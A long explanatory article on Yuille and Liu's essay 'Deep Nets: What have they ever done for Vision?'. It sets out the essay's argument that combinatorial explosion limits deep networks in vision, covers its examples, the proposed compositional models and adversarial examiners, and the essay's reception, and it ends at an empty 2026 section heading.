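# "Deep Nets: What have they ever done for Vision?" by Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu: its argument, its reception and its predictions

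## What is the essay, whom was it written for, and what is its verdict?

*Deep Nets: What have they ever done for Vision?* is an opinion paper about computer vision, the branch of computer science that tries to work out from images what is in the world. Alan Yuille and Chenxi Liu (2018) posted it in May 2018 and revised it until the *International Journal of Computer Vision* published it online in November 2020. They credit neural networks with enormous successes in vision, but argue that the networks, in their form at the time, were unlikely ever to match the flexibility of human vision, because real scenes vary in more ways than any collection of images can cover.

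Yuille, a professor of cognitive science and computer science at Johns Hopkins University, trained as a theoretical physicist and has worked on vision since the 1980s. Liu, also at Johns Hopkins, had written papers with him on using a computer to search for good network designs.

### Deep Nets, annotated data and AlexNet

"Deep Net" is the essay's name for a neural network with many layers. An image goes in as a grid of numbers. The first layer takes weighted sums over small patches of the grid and applies a simple cut-off to each sum. The next layers do the same with the results of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score to every possible answer, such as "penguin" or "chihuahua". The weights start out arbitrary, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them. It feeds in an image, compares the network's answer with the correct one, adjusts each weight slightly in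 the direction that would have made the answer less wrong, and repeats this over the whole collection of images many times.

In 2018, the correct answers mostly came from people. Annotated data are images that people have labelled with the answer the network should learn to give. A benchmark is a fixed set of test images with known answers that researchers use to compare their methods.

The most famous benchmark result in the field comes from *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012), which described a Deep Net with 60 million weights, now known as AlexNet. ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million labelled images. According to a 2016 blog summary of the paper, its yearly contest used about 1,000 categories, with 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for checking progress and 150,000 for the test. An entry could make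 five guesses per image, and the usual score was the top-5 error, the share of images for which none of the five was right. AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Few in the field had expected neural networks to succeed. Two earlier waves of enthusiasm for them, in the 1950s–60s and the 1980s–90s, had faded. In a note to the journal version, Yuille remembers that from the mid-1990s to the early 2000s the words "neural network" in the title of a conference submission were a good predictor of rejection. Most of the basic ideas behind the later successes existed by the 1990s, but large datasets and fast chips did not. The Computer History Museum's *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* describes ImageNet, neural networks and Nvidia's system for programming graphics chips as fairly niche before 2012. As late as August 2011, participants at an MIT workshop on the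 frontiers of computer vision, run by Yuille and Aude Oliva, disagreed enormously about whether Deep Nets had a future in the field. Yann LeCun, who had kept working on them, correctly predicted that everybody would soon be using them. Yuille and Liu's account of this history is partly critical of their own field.

### Five versions and a hardening verdict

The essay first came out on 10 May 2018, as a preprint and as a memo of the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, which supported the work. The preprint was revised on 11 January 2019. On 9 February 2019, Yuille and Liu published a shorter version, *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them*, in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. They posted a preprint revision marked as major on 16 October 2020 and the last one on 25 November 2020. The journal article, cited as Yuille and Liu (2021), is on pages 781–802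 of volume 129.

Yuille and Liu became more pessimistic about Deep Nets across three versions of the abstract. In May 2018 they thought it unlikely that Deep Nets "in their current form" would be "the best long-term solution" for building intelligent machines or for understanding the brain, though many aspects of them would probably survive. They added that such methods "may run into fundamental difficulties" with the complexity of natural images. The January 2019 abstract has the same sentences but adds that this complexity "can lead to a combinatorial explosion", meaning that the number of possible images multiplies as objects, viewpoints, lighting and background vary together. In the journal version, Yuille and Liu dropped the remark about many aspects surviving and made the combinatorial explosion the centre of the abstract. They wrote that Deep Nets in their current form are "unlikely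 to be able to overcome ...", by which they meant this explosion, and added the slogan "big data is not enough".

Doubting that a method is the best long-term solution only means expecting something better to come along, and the method may do very well until then. Saying that it will probably fail at the field's fundamental problem is a stronger claim, and easier to check later. Smaller edits also make the essay more critical of Deep Nets. It describes understanding of their inner workings as "gradual, though incomplete" in May 2018, "only partial" in January 2019 and "limited" in the journal, and "enormous successes" become "many successes".

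The body of the essay stayed more hedged than its abstract. In the October 2020 revision, Yuille and Liu ask whether more annotation, more data and better training objectives might be enough to overcome some or even all of Deep Nets' limitations. They think not, unless the algorithms change so much that "they should probably be renamed", but concede that "we cannot say for sure". All the abstracts restrict the verdict to Deep Nets "in their current form", and Yuille and Liu never specify how much a Deep Net would have to change before it counted as something else. Readers who want to test the verdict against later systems have to decide that themselves.

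The 2020 revision also has a section on vision systems in use outside universities, which was not in the January 2019 outline. It covers robotaxis in the rain, cancer detectors that work on one hospital's scanners but fail on another's, and face-analysis systems that treat under-represented groups unfairly. Yuille and Liu thought flawed testing was no longer an academic matter.

### Title, tone and readers

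The title comes from *Monty Python's Life of Brian*, in which a rebel against Roman rule asks what the Romans have ever done for us, and his comrades keep naming things, including the aqueduct, sanitation and the roads. A footnote links to the clip. In keeping with the joke, Yuille and Liu describe what deep nets have achieved before they turn to their complaints.

In the introduction to the January 2019 revision, Yuille and Liu say the essay grew out of conversations about Deep Nets with people they met through their research, who worked in cognitive science, computer science, applied mathematics, engineering, neuroscience, physics and radiology. They spent half the time criticising the networks and "the other half praising them and defending them against their critics". Quite often, people told them that Deep Nets could never do things they knew the networks could already do. They mention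 recent critiques by Adnan Darwiche and Gary Marcus, who had argued that Deep Nets are useful tools but would need other methods as well to reach human-level intelligence, and they present their own essay as an attempt at balance.

The essay is written for people in neighbouring fields as much as for specialists. It contains almost no mathematics, and Yuille and Liu offer its references as entry points into a literature too large to review. Yuille himself used it as an introduction. In the slides for a later talk, he recommends it under the heading "Deep Networks are Extremely Innovative", next to examples of Deep Nets finding pancreatic tumours in hospital scans. He calls this task ideal for Deep Nets wherever doctors can supply the annotations.

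For the neuroscientists and psychologists among these readers, the question was whether Deep Nets explain the brain. Yuille and Liu point out that the networks predict brain scans and the responses of some visual neurons quite well, and let vision scientists test theories on real photographs instead of dots and gratings. But they call this a starting point, because real neurons come in over a hundred types, signals in the brain also run from higher areas back to lower ones, and infants learn to see by exploring the world without anyone labelling it.

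Yuille and Liu also complain about fashion in the field. It was once hard to publish on neural networks, but in January 2019 they write that "it sometimes seems hard to publish anything that is not neural network related". They suspect that the field would move faster if researchers pursued a diversity of approaches, and they worry about courses dropping older techniques that somebody later has to rediscover. Yuille had a stake in both sides. He had worked for decades on models that build up a scene explicitly from parts, the approach the essay ends up recommending, and he is also a co-author of DeepLab, a well-known Deep Net that assigns every pixel of an image to a category.

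In the abstracts of May 2018 and January 2019, Yuille and Liu warn that the paper is "slightly biased towards work from our group". "Slightly" understates the bias, because both of the essay's most memorable examples, a sofa and a monkey, come from studies that Yuille co-authored. The essay also cites several similar failures reported by other groups, but its cases were chosen to make a point, and it gives no estimate of how often Deep Nets fail.

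### Where Deep Nets had won

Deep Nets have had many successes. After AlexNet, successive designs reduced the error in object classification, where the task is to name the main object in an image. Object detection also requires finding the objects in a larger scene, so researchers added a first stage that proposes boxes that might contain an object. A Deep Net then classifies the contents of each box. On PASCAL, the main detection benchmark before ImageNet, this approach beat the previous best method, Deformable Part Models, which represent an object as parts joined by flexible links.

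That victory depended on transfer learning, which later became routine. PASCAL was too small to train a Deep Net from scratch, and the first attempts had failed. ImageNet was almost a hundred times larger, so researchers trained a network on ImageNet and then used its weights as the starting point for training on PASCAL. This works because much of what a network learns in one task (edges, textures, parts of objects) helps with another.

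Yuille and Liu also report large improvements in other classic tasks. Deep Nets had overtaken other methods at finding edges and working out which object an edge belongs to, dividing an image into labelled regions, locating the joints of a human body, recognising types of scene, and estimating depth from a pair of cameras or a single photograph. Face recognition was working on datasets of tens of millions of people. In the January 2019 text, they write that Deep Nets were "almost always outperforming alternative techniques". This is a strong statement from two advocates of other approaches, and it made their criticism hard to dismiss as resentment.

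### Three restrictions

What the authors deny is that any of this amounted to general-purpose vision. The January 2019 revision gives three reasons.

One limitation is that most networks did a single job. A Deep Net that sorts ImageNet's objects into categories cannot find an athlete's joints in a sports photograph. That task requires a new network, or at least retraining the old one with new annotations. Some networks, such as UberNet (2017), handled several tasks at once, but Yuille and Liu mostly saw "a growing zoo" of specialised designs. Human vision, by contrast, detects objects, divides them into parts, finds their outlines and judges their distance at the same time.

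Another limitation is that deep nets need many annotated images. This makes problems more work to solve and draws researchers towards those where labelling is easy. To annotate an image for object detection, a person draws a tight box around each object. Marking the joints of a body takes much more work, and for some visual tasks people cannot supply the labels at all. Computer graphics can provide labelled images without this work, since whoever builds an artificial scene knows exactly what is in it, but Yuille and Liu think the field will not rely on such images until they look more realistic. They also discuss methods that learn with few labels or none, and in The Gradient they rate the results as less impressive than those of ordinary training with labels.

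A network with an excellent benchmark score may fail badly on images from outside the benchmark, and this is the restriction that matters most for the rest of the essay. Every dataset has biases, which are patterns in its images that do not hold in the world. In Caltech101, an early dataset, fish were the only objects photographed against water, so a program could score well on fish by detecting water. Larger datasets reduce these problems but do not remove them. A dataset may also leave out cases that matter in use. Yuille and Liu remark that datasets for training self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road.

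Their main exhibit is the sofa. Weichao Qiu and Yuille had built UnrealCV, a tool that lets researchers control scenes in a video-game engine, and they used it to move a virtual camera around a sofa while a standard detector, Faster-RCNN, tried to find it. They measured average precision, a score that rewards a detector for finding the objects that are there and penalises false alarms; 1 is perfect. These are the scores Yuille and Liu reproduce, by the camera's elevation and its direction around the sofa, with one position blank:

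| Direction | Elevation 0° | Elevation 30° | Elevation 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | – | 0.900 | 0.255 |
| 135° | 0.713 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 180° | 0.769 | 0.588 | 0.148 |
| 225° | 0.930 | 1.000 | 0.296 |
| 270° | 0.319 | 0.710 | 0.649 |

The detector learned from photographs and was tested on a computer-generated sofa. With the camera 30 degrees up, at a direction of 135 degrees, its score is perfect. When the camera is raised to 60 degrees in the same direction, the score drops to 0.1. The sofa's artificiality alone cannot explain the drop, because the sofa is just as artificial in the positions where the score is perfect. Yuille and Liu suggest that perhaps biases in the training led the detector to favour particular viewpoints. They are right to be cautious, since the experiment shows that the detector is sensitive to viewpoint but does not test why.

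In The Gradient, Yuille and Liu also give three limitations, but they replace the complaint about single-purpose networks with one about over-sensitivity to image changes that would not fool a person. These changes include adversarial examples, which are images altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Yuille and Liu worry more about changes that anybody can see. Jianyu Wang, Yuille and colleagues pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, and the Deep Net then classified the monkey as a human and the guitar as a bird. With a motorbike in place of the guitar, it again classified the monkey as a human, and in a picture with a bicycle it classified the handlebar as a bird.

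Yuille and Liu keep the example in the October 2020 revision. They guess that the network made these mistakes because, in its training images, things near guitars are usually people, and brightly coloured things near a monkey in a jungle are more often birds than musical instruments. If so, each mistake was a reasonable inference given what the network had seen. Yuille and Liu also mention similar findings from other groups: pasting an elephant into a picture of a living room disrupted the detection of objects there, and early captioning systems failed to mention giraffes that were not standing near trees, because giraffes in the training images always were. A handful of doctored pictures cannot show how common such errors are, but they do suggest a cause, which Yuille and Liu think is the limited number of settings in which any dataset shows an object.

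## Why did Yuille and Liu think that big data would not be enough?

A larger dataset is the obvious remedy for a network that has seen objects in too few settings, and Yuille and Liu accepted that it may work for particular tasks. In January 2019 they wrote that none of the failures they described was necessarily a deal-breaker. But they saw these failures as early signs of the combinatorial explosion, which they expected to become a bigger problem as researchers moved on to harder tasks in less controlled conditions.

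### Counting the pictures of one object

If you build a scene by picking objects from a list and placing them, each object you add multiplies the number of possible scenes by the number of ways to choose and place it. Even a single object can be partly hidden by others in an enormous number of ways.

The essay's worked example has only one object, drawn by a graphics program with 13 parameters. Yuille lists them in his 2018 talk *When Big Datasets are Not Enough*. Four describe the camera (its direction, elevation, tilt and distance) and four describe the lighting, such as the number, type, position and colour of the lamps. One describes the object's texture and another its material. The last three describe the layout (the background, the foreground, and the object's position, which determines what hides it). If each parameter can take 1,000 values, the program can draw 1,000¹³ = 10³⁹ different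 images.

A person who sees 30 images a second, day and night, sees 30 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365, or roughly 10⁹, in a year. At that rate, looking at all the pictures of this one object would take 10³⁰ years, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. There are also far more pictures of the object than the 15 million images in ImageNet.

The choice of 1,000 values per parameter is arbitrary, and the total depends heavily on it. A thousand camera directions are about a third of a degree apart, and a learner doesn't need to see a sofa from all of them. With ten values per parameter the total drops to 10¹³ images, which would still take ten thousand years to look at. With three it is about 1.6 million, a fraction of ImageNet. Yuille and Liu do not discuss how finely a learner has to sample each parameter. Their argument still holds, because real scenes have far more than 13 parameters. With *k*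 values for each of *n* parameters there are *kⁿ* images, so as *n* grows, even a coarse sampling gives too many images to collect.

### What a random sample can and cannot do

Training a network on one set of images and testing it on another is sound if both sets are drawn at random from the same source and are large enough to represent it. Yuille and Liu think this method is unsound when the number of possible images is combinatorially large, because the training set then omits nearly all the combinations the network will have to handle, and the test set omits nearly all those on which it might fail. They ask how to train a network on a finite dataset so that it does well on the vastly larger set of real images, and how to check whether it does.

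However, a random sample can be accurate no matter how large the population is. A poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for a country of 300 million as for one of 3 million, because its error depends on the number of people asked. Similarly, 10,000 images drawn at random from the world would be enough to estimate a network's average error rate to within about one percentage point, even if the world held 10³⁹ images.

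Something similar holds for training. Yuille and Liu mention Probably Approximately Correct theorems, which bound the chance that a learner has missed the structure of its data. In the simplest of them, a learner chooses from a finite set of *H* candidate rules, one of which is right, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. Then (ln *H* + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples are enough to keep its error rate below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of possible images does not appear in the formula. The theorem is of little practical use for Deep Nets, since *H* is astronomically large for a network with 60 million adjustable weights, but fewer examples than the formula gives might also be enough.

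One better reason to distrust a benchmark score is that its images aren't a random sample of the world, because photographers choose what to photograph and from where. Another is that an average hides rare disasters. A situation that occurs once in a million images has only a 1% chance of appearing in a set of 10,000. In *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner*, Shu, Liu and colleagues (2020) imagine a test for self-driving cars with a million images of clear road and one of a baby in front of the car. A program that never stopped the car would get 99.9999% of the images right.

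### The dictionary of templates

Yuille and Liu offer a rough picture of how Deep Nets work to explain why these networks in particular should suffer from gaps in their training images. They think of the weights as a "dictionary of templates". A template is a pattern that the network compares with part of the image, and the closer the match, the stronger the response. The templates in the lowest layers are small patterns such as edges. Those in higher layers are larger and depend less on exact position and detail. The last layers are harder to interpret, but presumably they decide on an answer from the templates that matched.

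A dictionary like this can hold an enormous variety of patterns and interpolate between them. A network trained on cars photographed at 30 and 50 degrees will probably recognize one at 40. But it "cannot extrapolate much beyond the patterns" in its training data, so it may fail to recognize a car seen from underneath.

Some evidence supports this picture. Researchers found individual units that responded to objects in networks trained to recognise types of scene, and units that responded to parts of objects in networks trained on objects. Yuille's group found patterns of activity that roughly matched the parts of vehicles. Yuille and Liu call such studies encouraging but "fairly impressionistic", and they later conceded that the comparison with templates is weaker for the higher layers of some newer designs.

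*A Spline Theory of Deep Learning* (2018) proves that, for a large class of Deep Nets, the output for any given image is an affine function of that image (a weighted sum plus a constant). The network therefore does compare the image with a template for each category, but it builds those templates from its weights afresh for each image. This makes it different from a dictionary, which covers only what somebody has entered. The network might produce a suitable template for a combination that was absent from its training data, although the proof does not show that it will.

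### Thirteen thousand values instead of 10³⁹ images

The argument so far does not show that a learner must see a large share of the possible images. If the learner works out the effect of each of the 13 parameters separately, such as viewpoint or texture, it has 13 × 1,000 = 13,000 values to learn. Every image shows one value of each parameter, so 1,000 well-chosen images could show all 13,000 values once.

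The learner would also need to know how the parameters combine, because a glossy surface looks different under a lamp than under an overcast sky. But those rules are the same in every scene, and the graphics program contains them in a finite number of lines. Later in the essay, Yuille and Liu themselves note that all 10³⁹ images come from just 13 parameters, and they see this as a reason to hope that computers can model how images arise.

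Human vision supports the same objection. Yuille and Liu call the 10⁹ images that a person sees in a year "big, but not combinatorial", yet people routinely recognise familiar things in new surroundings. Since people can manage on finite data, "big data is not enough" can only mean that it is not enough for Deep Nets.

The argument also assumes that Deep Nets do not learn to separate factors such as viewpoint, lighting and background. A network that stores patterns in which these are mixed together may need new examples for every new mixture, but the explosion in combinations is mostly harmless if the network separates them. In January 2019, Yuille and Liu called it "an open issue" whether Deep Nets can learn features that "factorize" different visual properties, so this assumption was a conjecture. Mistakes like the one about the monkey with the guitar make it plausible, since that network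 had clearly not separated the animal from its surroundings. But those mistakes were made by particular networks trained on the datasets of the time, and only experiments with more varied data could show whether the failure was permanent.

### The exceptions and the escape clause

Yuille and Liu do not expect the combinatorial explosion everywhere. Their main exception is medical imaging, where they think Deep Nets are "likely to be extremely successful" because the surroundings of an organ hardly vary. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum. Restricted conditions also help with face recognition, and they note that computers can outperform people at recognising hundreds of millions of faces if the faces are front-on, reasonably lit and mostly unobstructed. They put videos of people interacting with the world at the other extreme.

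Medical imaging is a less secure exception than it looks. A task avoids the combinatorial explosion only if everything that affects the image stays within narrow limits. Anatomy is fairly constant, but scanners, hospitals and diseases vary. Yuille and Liu themselves list a missed tumour among the rare failures that could be disastrous.

Yuille and Liu do not define "in their current form", so a defender of their verdict could dismiss any successful network as a new form. They think Deep Nets lack an explicit representation of parts, rules and causes, and a stricter test can start from there. If a network learned from data alone, without anyone building such a representation into it, and still handled new combinations reliably, it would count against the argument, however much its size or design differed from those of 2018 networks. A network that succeeded only after its designers had added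 a 3D model of objects would support the argument.

### Parts, rules and causes

To address the training problem, Yuille and Liu recommend compositional models, which explicitly represent a scene as parts made of smaller parts, with a grammar that specifies how they may fit together. They hope that a computer can learn the parts and the grammar from a limited number of images and then apply them to combinations that were not in those images. The same representation can serve several tasks, because a model that locates an object's parts can also find the object and trace its outline. In The Gradient, Yuille and Liu grant that Deep Nets are compositional in a weaker sense, because they compute high-level features from low-level ones. But nothing in a standard network explicitly marks one pattern as a part of another.

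Yuille and Liu illustrate the idea with three "microworlds" made of letters. In the simplest, the letters do not overlap and are easy to read. The other two add different fonts, bars and fragments that cover much of the letters. Suppose a program places ten letters one after another, choosing each time from 26 letters and 100 positions. It can produce 2,600¹⁰, or about 10³⁴, different sequences of placements. But a reader who knows the 26 shapes and understands that one object can cover another has little more to learn.

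Such a reader can use analysis by synthesis, interpreting an image by finding the scene that would have generated it. Detectors for strokes and corners first propose letters that might be present. The model then works out what the image would look like if each proposal were right, and keeps or rejects the proposal accordingly. If a bar covers half of an R, the model can use the bar to "explain away" the missing half.

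In *Vision as Bayesian Inference*, Yuille writes the principle as Bayes' theorem, P(S|I) = P(I|S) P(S) / P(I), where S is a scene and I an image. P(I|S) is the probability that the scene would produce the image, and P(S) is the probability of the scene before the image is seen. A Deep Net learns P(S|I) directly, without modelling how scenes produce images, which Yuille calls "sophisticated regression". He also recalls two mathematical geniuses arguing heatedly over whether the Bayesian approach is practical for real images.

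The hardest microworld is essentially a CAPTCHA, the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs. Yuille and Liu cite a compositional system by Dileep George and colleagues that read CAPTCHAs well, where Deep Nets did much worse. This result supports compositional models, but letters are a favourable case. Assigning probabilities to whole images is difficult, and Yuille and Liu name letters, faces and regular textures as the few exceptions. Success with letters is therefore weak evidence that a compositional system could handle images of kitchens or streets.

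Yuille and Liu want models of causes as well as parts. They argue that infants learn how objects behave and so can predict what will happen in situations they have not met. They compare this with astronomy, where Ptolemy's model of the solar system predicted the planets' motion very accurately but needed a lot of data to fix its many epicycles, while Newton's laws had few free parameters and explained the motion.

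Yuille and Liu acknowledge that learning a compositional model is hard because the computer must learn both the building blocks and the grammar, "and even the nature of the grammars is debatable". They report only "some limited success" in learning a hierarchy of parts from edges upwards. In 2019 they were therefore comparing deep nets, which worked on many benchmarks, with compositional models that worked mainly on letters and a few kinds of object.

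Yuille's later slides describe a compromise that builds the generative model on the features a Deep Net computes instead of on raw pixels. The model learns which features to expect at each position of an object, and a separate, simpler model represents whatever might be covering the object. At each position, whichever model fits the features better accounts for them, so a tree in front of a car need not count as evidence against the car.

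Another project in the slides takes its causal model from computer graphics. The researchers marked the joints on one virtual horse and one virtual tiger, generated many pictures of them and trained a network to find the joints of real animals. Trained on heavily varied artificial pictures, the network scored 60.84. Adding real pictures without labels raised the score to 70.77. Training on labelled real pictures gave 78.98, and combining those with artificial pictures gave 82.43. The results support using 3D models. They also suggest that a fairly ordinary Deep Net can improve a lot with more data of the right kind.

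### Letting the worst enemy set the test

To address the testing problem, Yuille and Liu propose looking for a system's worst cases, as engineers do when they search an aircraft for weak points. This is easiest when researchers already know what causes trouble. Programs that estimate depth from two cameras struggle with shiny, transparent and textureless surfaces, so Yuille's group varied these "hazardous factors" in virtual scenes and tested five programs. Overall performance was only loosely correlated with performance on the difficult surfaces, at 0.25 for shiny, 0.41 for textureless and 0.43 for transparent ones. These figures are rough because they come from only five programs, but they show how a good average can hide poor performance on difficult surfaces.

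For most tasks, nobody knows the hazards in advance. In the 2018 talk, Yuille advised, "Let your worst enemy test your algorithm!" His group made small changes to the lighting, position, rotation and colour of virtual objects, and in one case a network mistook an altered cap for a helmet. But these changes fooled AlexNet on only 14 of 102 images, and ResNet34, a newer and deeper network, on only 6. Changing the pixels directly fooled AlexNet on 99 images and ResNet34 on all 102.

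The adversarial examiner of Shu and colleagues searches much more widely. An ordinary test averages a network's loss, a measure of how wrong it is, over a fixed set of images. The examiner takes an object *z* and looks for the viewing conditions *s* that make the loss as large as possible, then averages over *N* objects:

(1/*N*) Σ max over *s* of *L*(*f*(*g*(*z*, *s*)), *y*(*z*))

Here *g* is the graphics program that draws the object, *f* is the network, *y* is the correct answer and *L* is the loss. The examiner cannot try every *s*, so it searches for the network's weaknesses. It draws a picture, records the loss, uses the result to choose the next conditions, and repeats this up to 500 times per object.

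Shu and colleagues tried two ways of choosing test conditions. The first uses reinforcement learning, with a small network that picks a value for each parameter in turn and receives a reward when the tested network does badly. The second, Bayesian optimisation, estimates the tested network's loss across all conditions and updates the estimate after each test. It then tries the conditions where the loss might be highest, given the uncertainty in the estimate.

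They trained AlexNet and ResNet34 on ShapeNet, a collection of 51,190 virtual objects in 55 categories, with ten randomly varied pictures of each training object. The examiner controlled nine lighting and camera parameters. For each category, it tested each network on the held-out object that the network recognised most confidently, which should have favoured the network. The table gives the average probability that the networks assigned to the correct category.

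| Network | Search method | Start | 100 rounds | 300 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Reinforcement learning | 63.98% | 65.91% | 18.92% | 2.27% |
| AlexNet | Bayesian optimisation | 60.05% | 43.58% | 29.98% | 25.43% |
| ResNet34 | Reinforcement learning | 69.03% | 68.58% | 38.86% | 13.13% |
| ResNet34 | Bayesian optimisation | 64.19% | 54.89% | 48.07% | 45.55% |

Bayesian optimisation found weaknesses sooner, but reinforcement learning eventually found worse ones. To check that the examiner finds real gaps, Shu and colleagues trained a network without views from high above or far below. When they tested it on a can, the failures clustered in those missing views.

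Shu and colleagues also trained ResNet34 with one, two, five or ten pictures per object. After 200 rounds of the examiner's reinforcement learning, the probability of the correct answer was 18.92%, 35.05%, 57.43% and 63.81% respectively. The examiner varied nine parameters with 100 values each, which allows 10¹⁸ views of every object. Ten pictures are a tiny sample of those views, so it would be odd for them to help this much if the network needed to see most combinations. But each additional picture helped less, and 500 rounds were enough to make even the network trained on ten pictures fail.

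The low scores need careful interpretation. The method assumes that a person could still name the object under every condition the examiner may choose, but Shu and colleagues do not report testing this on people. They found bowls and barrels especially vulnerable because the two look alike from below, where a person might confuse them too. A worst-case score also does not measure how often those conditions occur in practice. The combinatorial explosion limits the examiner as well, because 500 attempts out of 10¹⁸ can expose a weakness but cannot rule out others.

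## How was the essay read, cited and debated?

The debate over deep learning's flaws had begun before Yuille and Liu posted their essay. Two months earlier, in March 2018, the blog Thinking Complete published *Deep learning – deeper flaws?*, a review of several critiques of deep learning. One was by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on the mathematics of cause and effect and thinks that human-level reasoning requires explicit causal models. Another was by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, whose critique Yuille and Liu cite along with one by the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche.

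### Marcus and Darwiche

In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus lists ten limitations of deep learning and warns that it "may well be approaching a wall". He objects, for example, that it needs too much data, has no natural way to handle hierarchical structure and cannot by itself tell causes from correlations. He proposes combining networks with symbols, meaning explicit variables and rules like those in algebra. He made the case to a wider audience in the *Nautilus* article *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, where he points out that recognising the syllables in a sentence is different from understanding it.

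In *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2018), Darwiche distinguishes between fitting a function to data and reasoning with an explicit model of the world. He argues that deep learning's successes show how many practical tasks need only a fitted function, and that human-level intelligence also needs models. He opens with Pearl's remark that eagles and snakes see better than any laboratory system but cannot build a telescope.

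Yuille and Liu share much of this criticism, but they disagree with Darwiche about perception. Darwiche counts it among the abilities that a fitted function can supply, whereas Yuille and Liu think function fitting falls short even there, because seeing requires a model of objects and of how they produce images.

Yuille and Liu's tone was also more sympathetic. In January 2019 they borrowed the image of a wall, in a passage on how people draw visual analogies by comparing the parts or function of things as well as their looks. But they also defended Deep Nets against common complaints. They pointed out that every vision algorithm is open to adversarial attack, and that most of the alternatives would be much easier to fool. They reported that a network trained on many categories can learn a new one from a few examples. They compared this with a child who learns slowly at first and then speeds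 up, perhaps because the child can describe new objects in terms of familiar patterns.

Yuille and Liu's preferred remedy, compositional models, comes from a mathematical tradition called pattern theory. They quote one of its advocates, Stuart Geman: "the world is compositional or God exists". Geman's joke is that if the world were not built from reusable parts, God would have had to wire human intelligence by hand.

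Yuille and Liu come closest to Marcus when they discuss Neural Module Networks, which answer a question about a picture by combining small networks chosen and arranged to suit the question. One module might pick out red things, while another combines two conditions with a logical "and". Yuille, Liu and colleagues checked that the modules still did their intended jobs after being trained together. In contrast, standard Deep Nets generalised poorly on puzzles like those in IQ tests, where the solver must infer a rule from eight pictures in a three-by-three grid and supply the ninth. Yuille and Liu took both results as evidence for building explicit structure into networks.

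### Few direct replies

Published rebuttals of the essay itself are hard to find, perhaps because opponents had little to attack. Yuille and Liu praise Deep Nets at length and limit their verdict to the networks' "current form". They also added a disclaimer to the journal abstract that their views were not necessarily those of anybody else in computer vision. They received some criticism before publication, since they thank the journal's reviewers for feedback that "greatly improved the paper", but they don't say what the reviewers objected to.

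Louis Bouchard, who explains AI to non-experts, brought the essay to a general audience. In May 2021, the technology site HackerNoon published his *What Did AI Bring to Computer Vision?*, a video with a transcript on the successes and limitations of Deep Nets. Bouchard thought that people shared the strengths widely, while companies and even some researchers left out the weaknesses. His framing makes the essay sound more like an exposé than it is, because Yuille and Liu had been almost as worried about critics who underrated the networks.

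Researchers were meanwhile debating similar questions in at least three areas, and not everything they wrote was a response to Yuille and Liu. One area was shortcut learning, in which a network solves a task by relying on a clue that its designers did not intend it to use. In a note to the journal version, Yuille and Liu say that the monkey with the guitar illustrates this wider problem. They mention a network that was supposed to learn about objects by working out how patches of a photograph fit together. It could instead use chromatic aberration, the slight colour fringes that a lens produces, to locate each patch in the photograph.

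Researchers also debated whether Deep Nets are good models of human vision. Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021), in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, describe a "hot debate" over which of the networks' shortcomings are real failures and which are fixable. They think the main difficulty is that researchers often do not know which human functions a model needs to reproduce (whether it should see the same optical illusions as a person, for instance), and therefore what would refute it.

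This question exposes an ambiguity in using human vision as the standard, because a network can be judged by how well it works or by how closely it matches the way people see. Mistaking a monkey for a person is a bad error in a vision system, and it also suggests that the network does not see as people do. But people who are concentrating on something else can fail to notice a gorilla in plain view. A faithful model of human vision should make the same mistake, even though it would be a flaw in a security camera. The essay's main argument concerns machines that have to work in the real world, so it would still hold if neuroscientists settled on a different standard for models of the brain.

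In the third area, compositional generalisation, researchers study whether a system that knows the parts can handle new combinations of them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examines LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images, and reports that many plausible combinations of objects and attributes are rare or missing, such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple". It attributes the gaps to a "combinatorial explosion", a term Yuille and Liu also use. LAION-400M has more than 25 times as many images as ImageNet, so the finding supports their premise that even very large datasets leave out ordinary combinations. It does not establish their conclusion, because a network that has seen apples and melted things might still recognise a melted apple.

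### Compositional networks for hidden objects

Yuille's group kept working on its own alternative, using occlusion, where one object hides part of another, as the test case. The monkey pictures come from this work. In *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, which first appeared in 2017, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) concede that pattern theory had not yet produced algorithms that could compete with Deep Nets on real images, so they looked for usable parts inside a Deep Net.

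Wang and colleagues found recurring patterns, which they call visual concepts, in the joint activity of a Deep Net's units, and combined votes from several of them to locate each part of a vehicle. A half-hidden wheel can still get votes from its visible half and its surroundings. They then tested the method on pictures of vehicles with objects pasted over them. Neither their method nor the Deep Nets they compared it with had been trained on such pictures. When the pasted objects covered a lot of the vehicle, voting found the parts more reliably than the Deep Nets did.

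One objection to that comparison is that the Deep Nets might have done as well if they had trained on occluded pictures. Adam Kortylewski, Yuille and colleagues addressed this in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They kept the early layers of a Deep Net but replaced the final layers, which choose the category, with a compositional model. This is the compromise from Yuille's slides, with a separate model for whatever covers the object. The compositional part is differentiable, meaning that the effect of a small change in each weight can be calculated, so ordinary training can adjust the whole system together.

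Kortylewski and colleagues tested the new system on artificially occluded pictures and on photographs of objects that really were partly hidden. It outperformed standard Deep Nets by a wide margin, even when it had seen no occluded objects in training. Standard networks trained on many artificially occluded pictures still did not classify occluded objects robustly. The new system could also show where the covering object was, although its training labels gave only the category of the main object.

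These results are better evidence for the essay's remedy than the success with CAPTCHAs, because they involve real photographs and answer the objection about training data. The designers also built the relevant structure into the system, as the argument for compositional models recommends. However, the task was only to name one main object from a short list of rigid objects such as cars and aeroplanes. Recognising a car partly hidden by a tree does not show that a model can interpret a whole street scene. The system was also compared with the standard networks of 2020, which were trained on far less data than later ones.

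### What Yuille concedes in 2026

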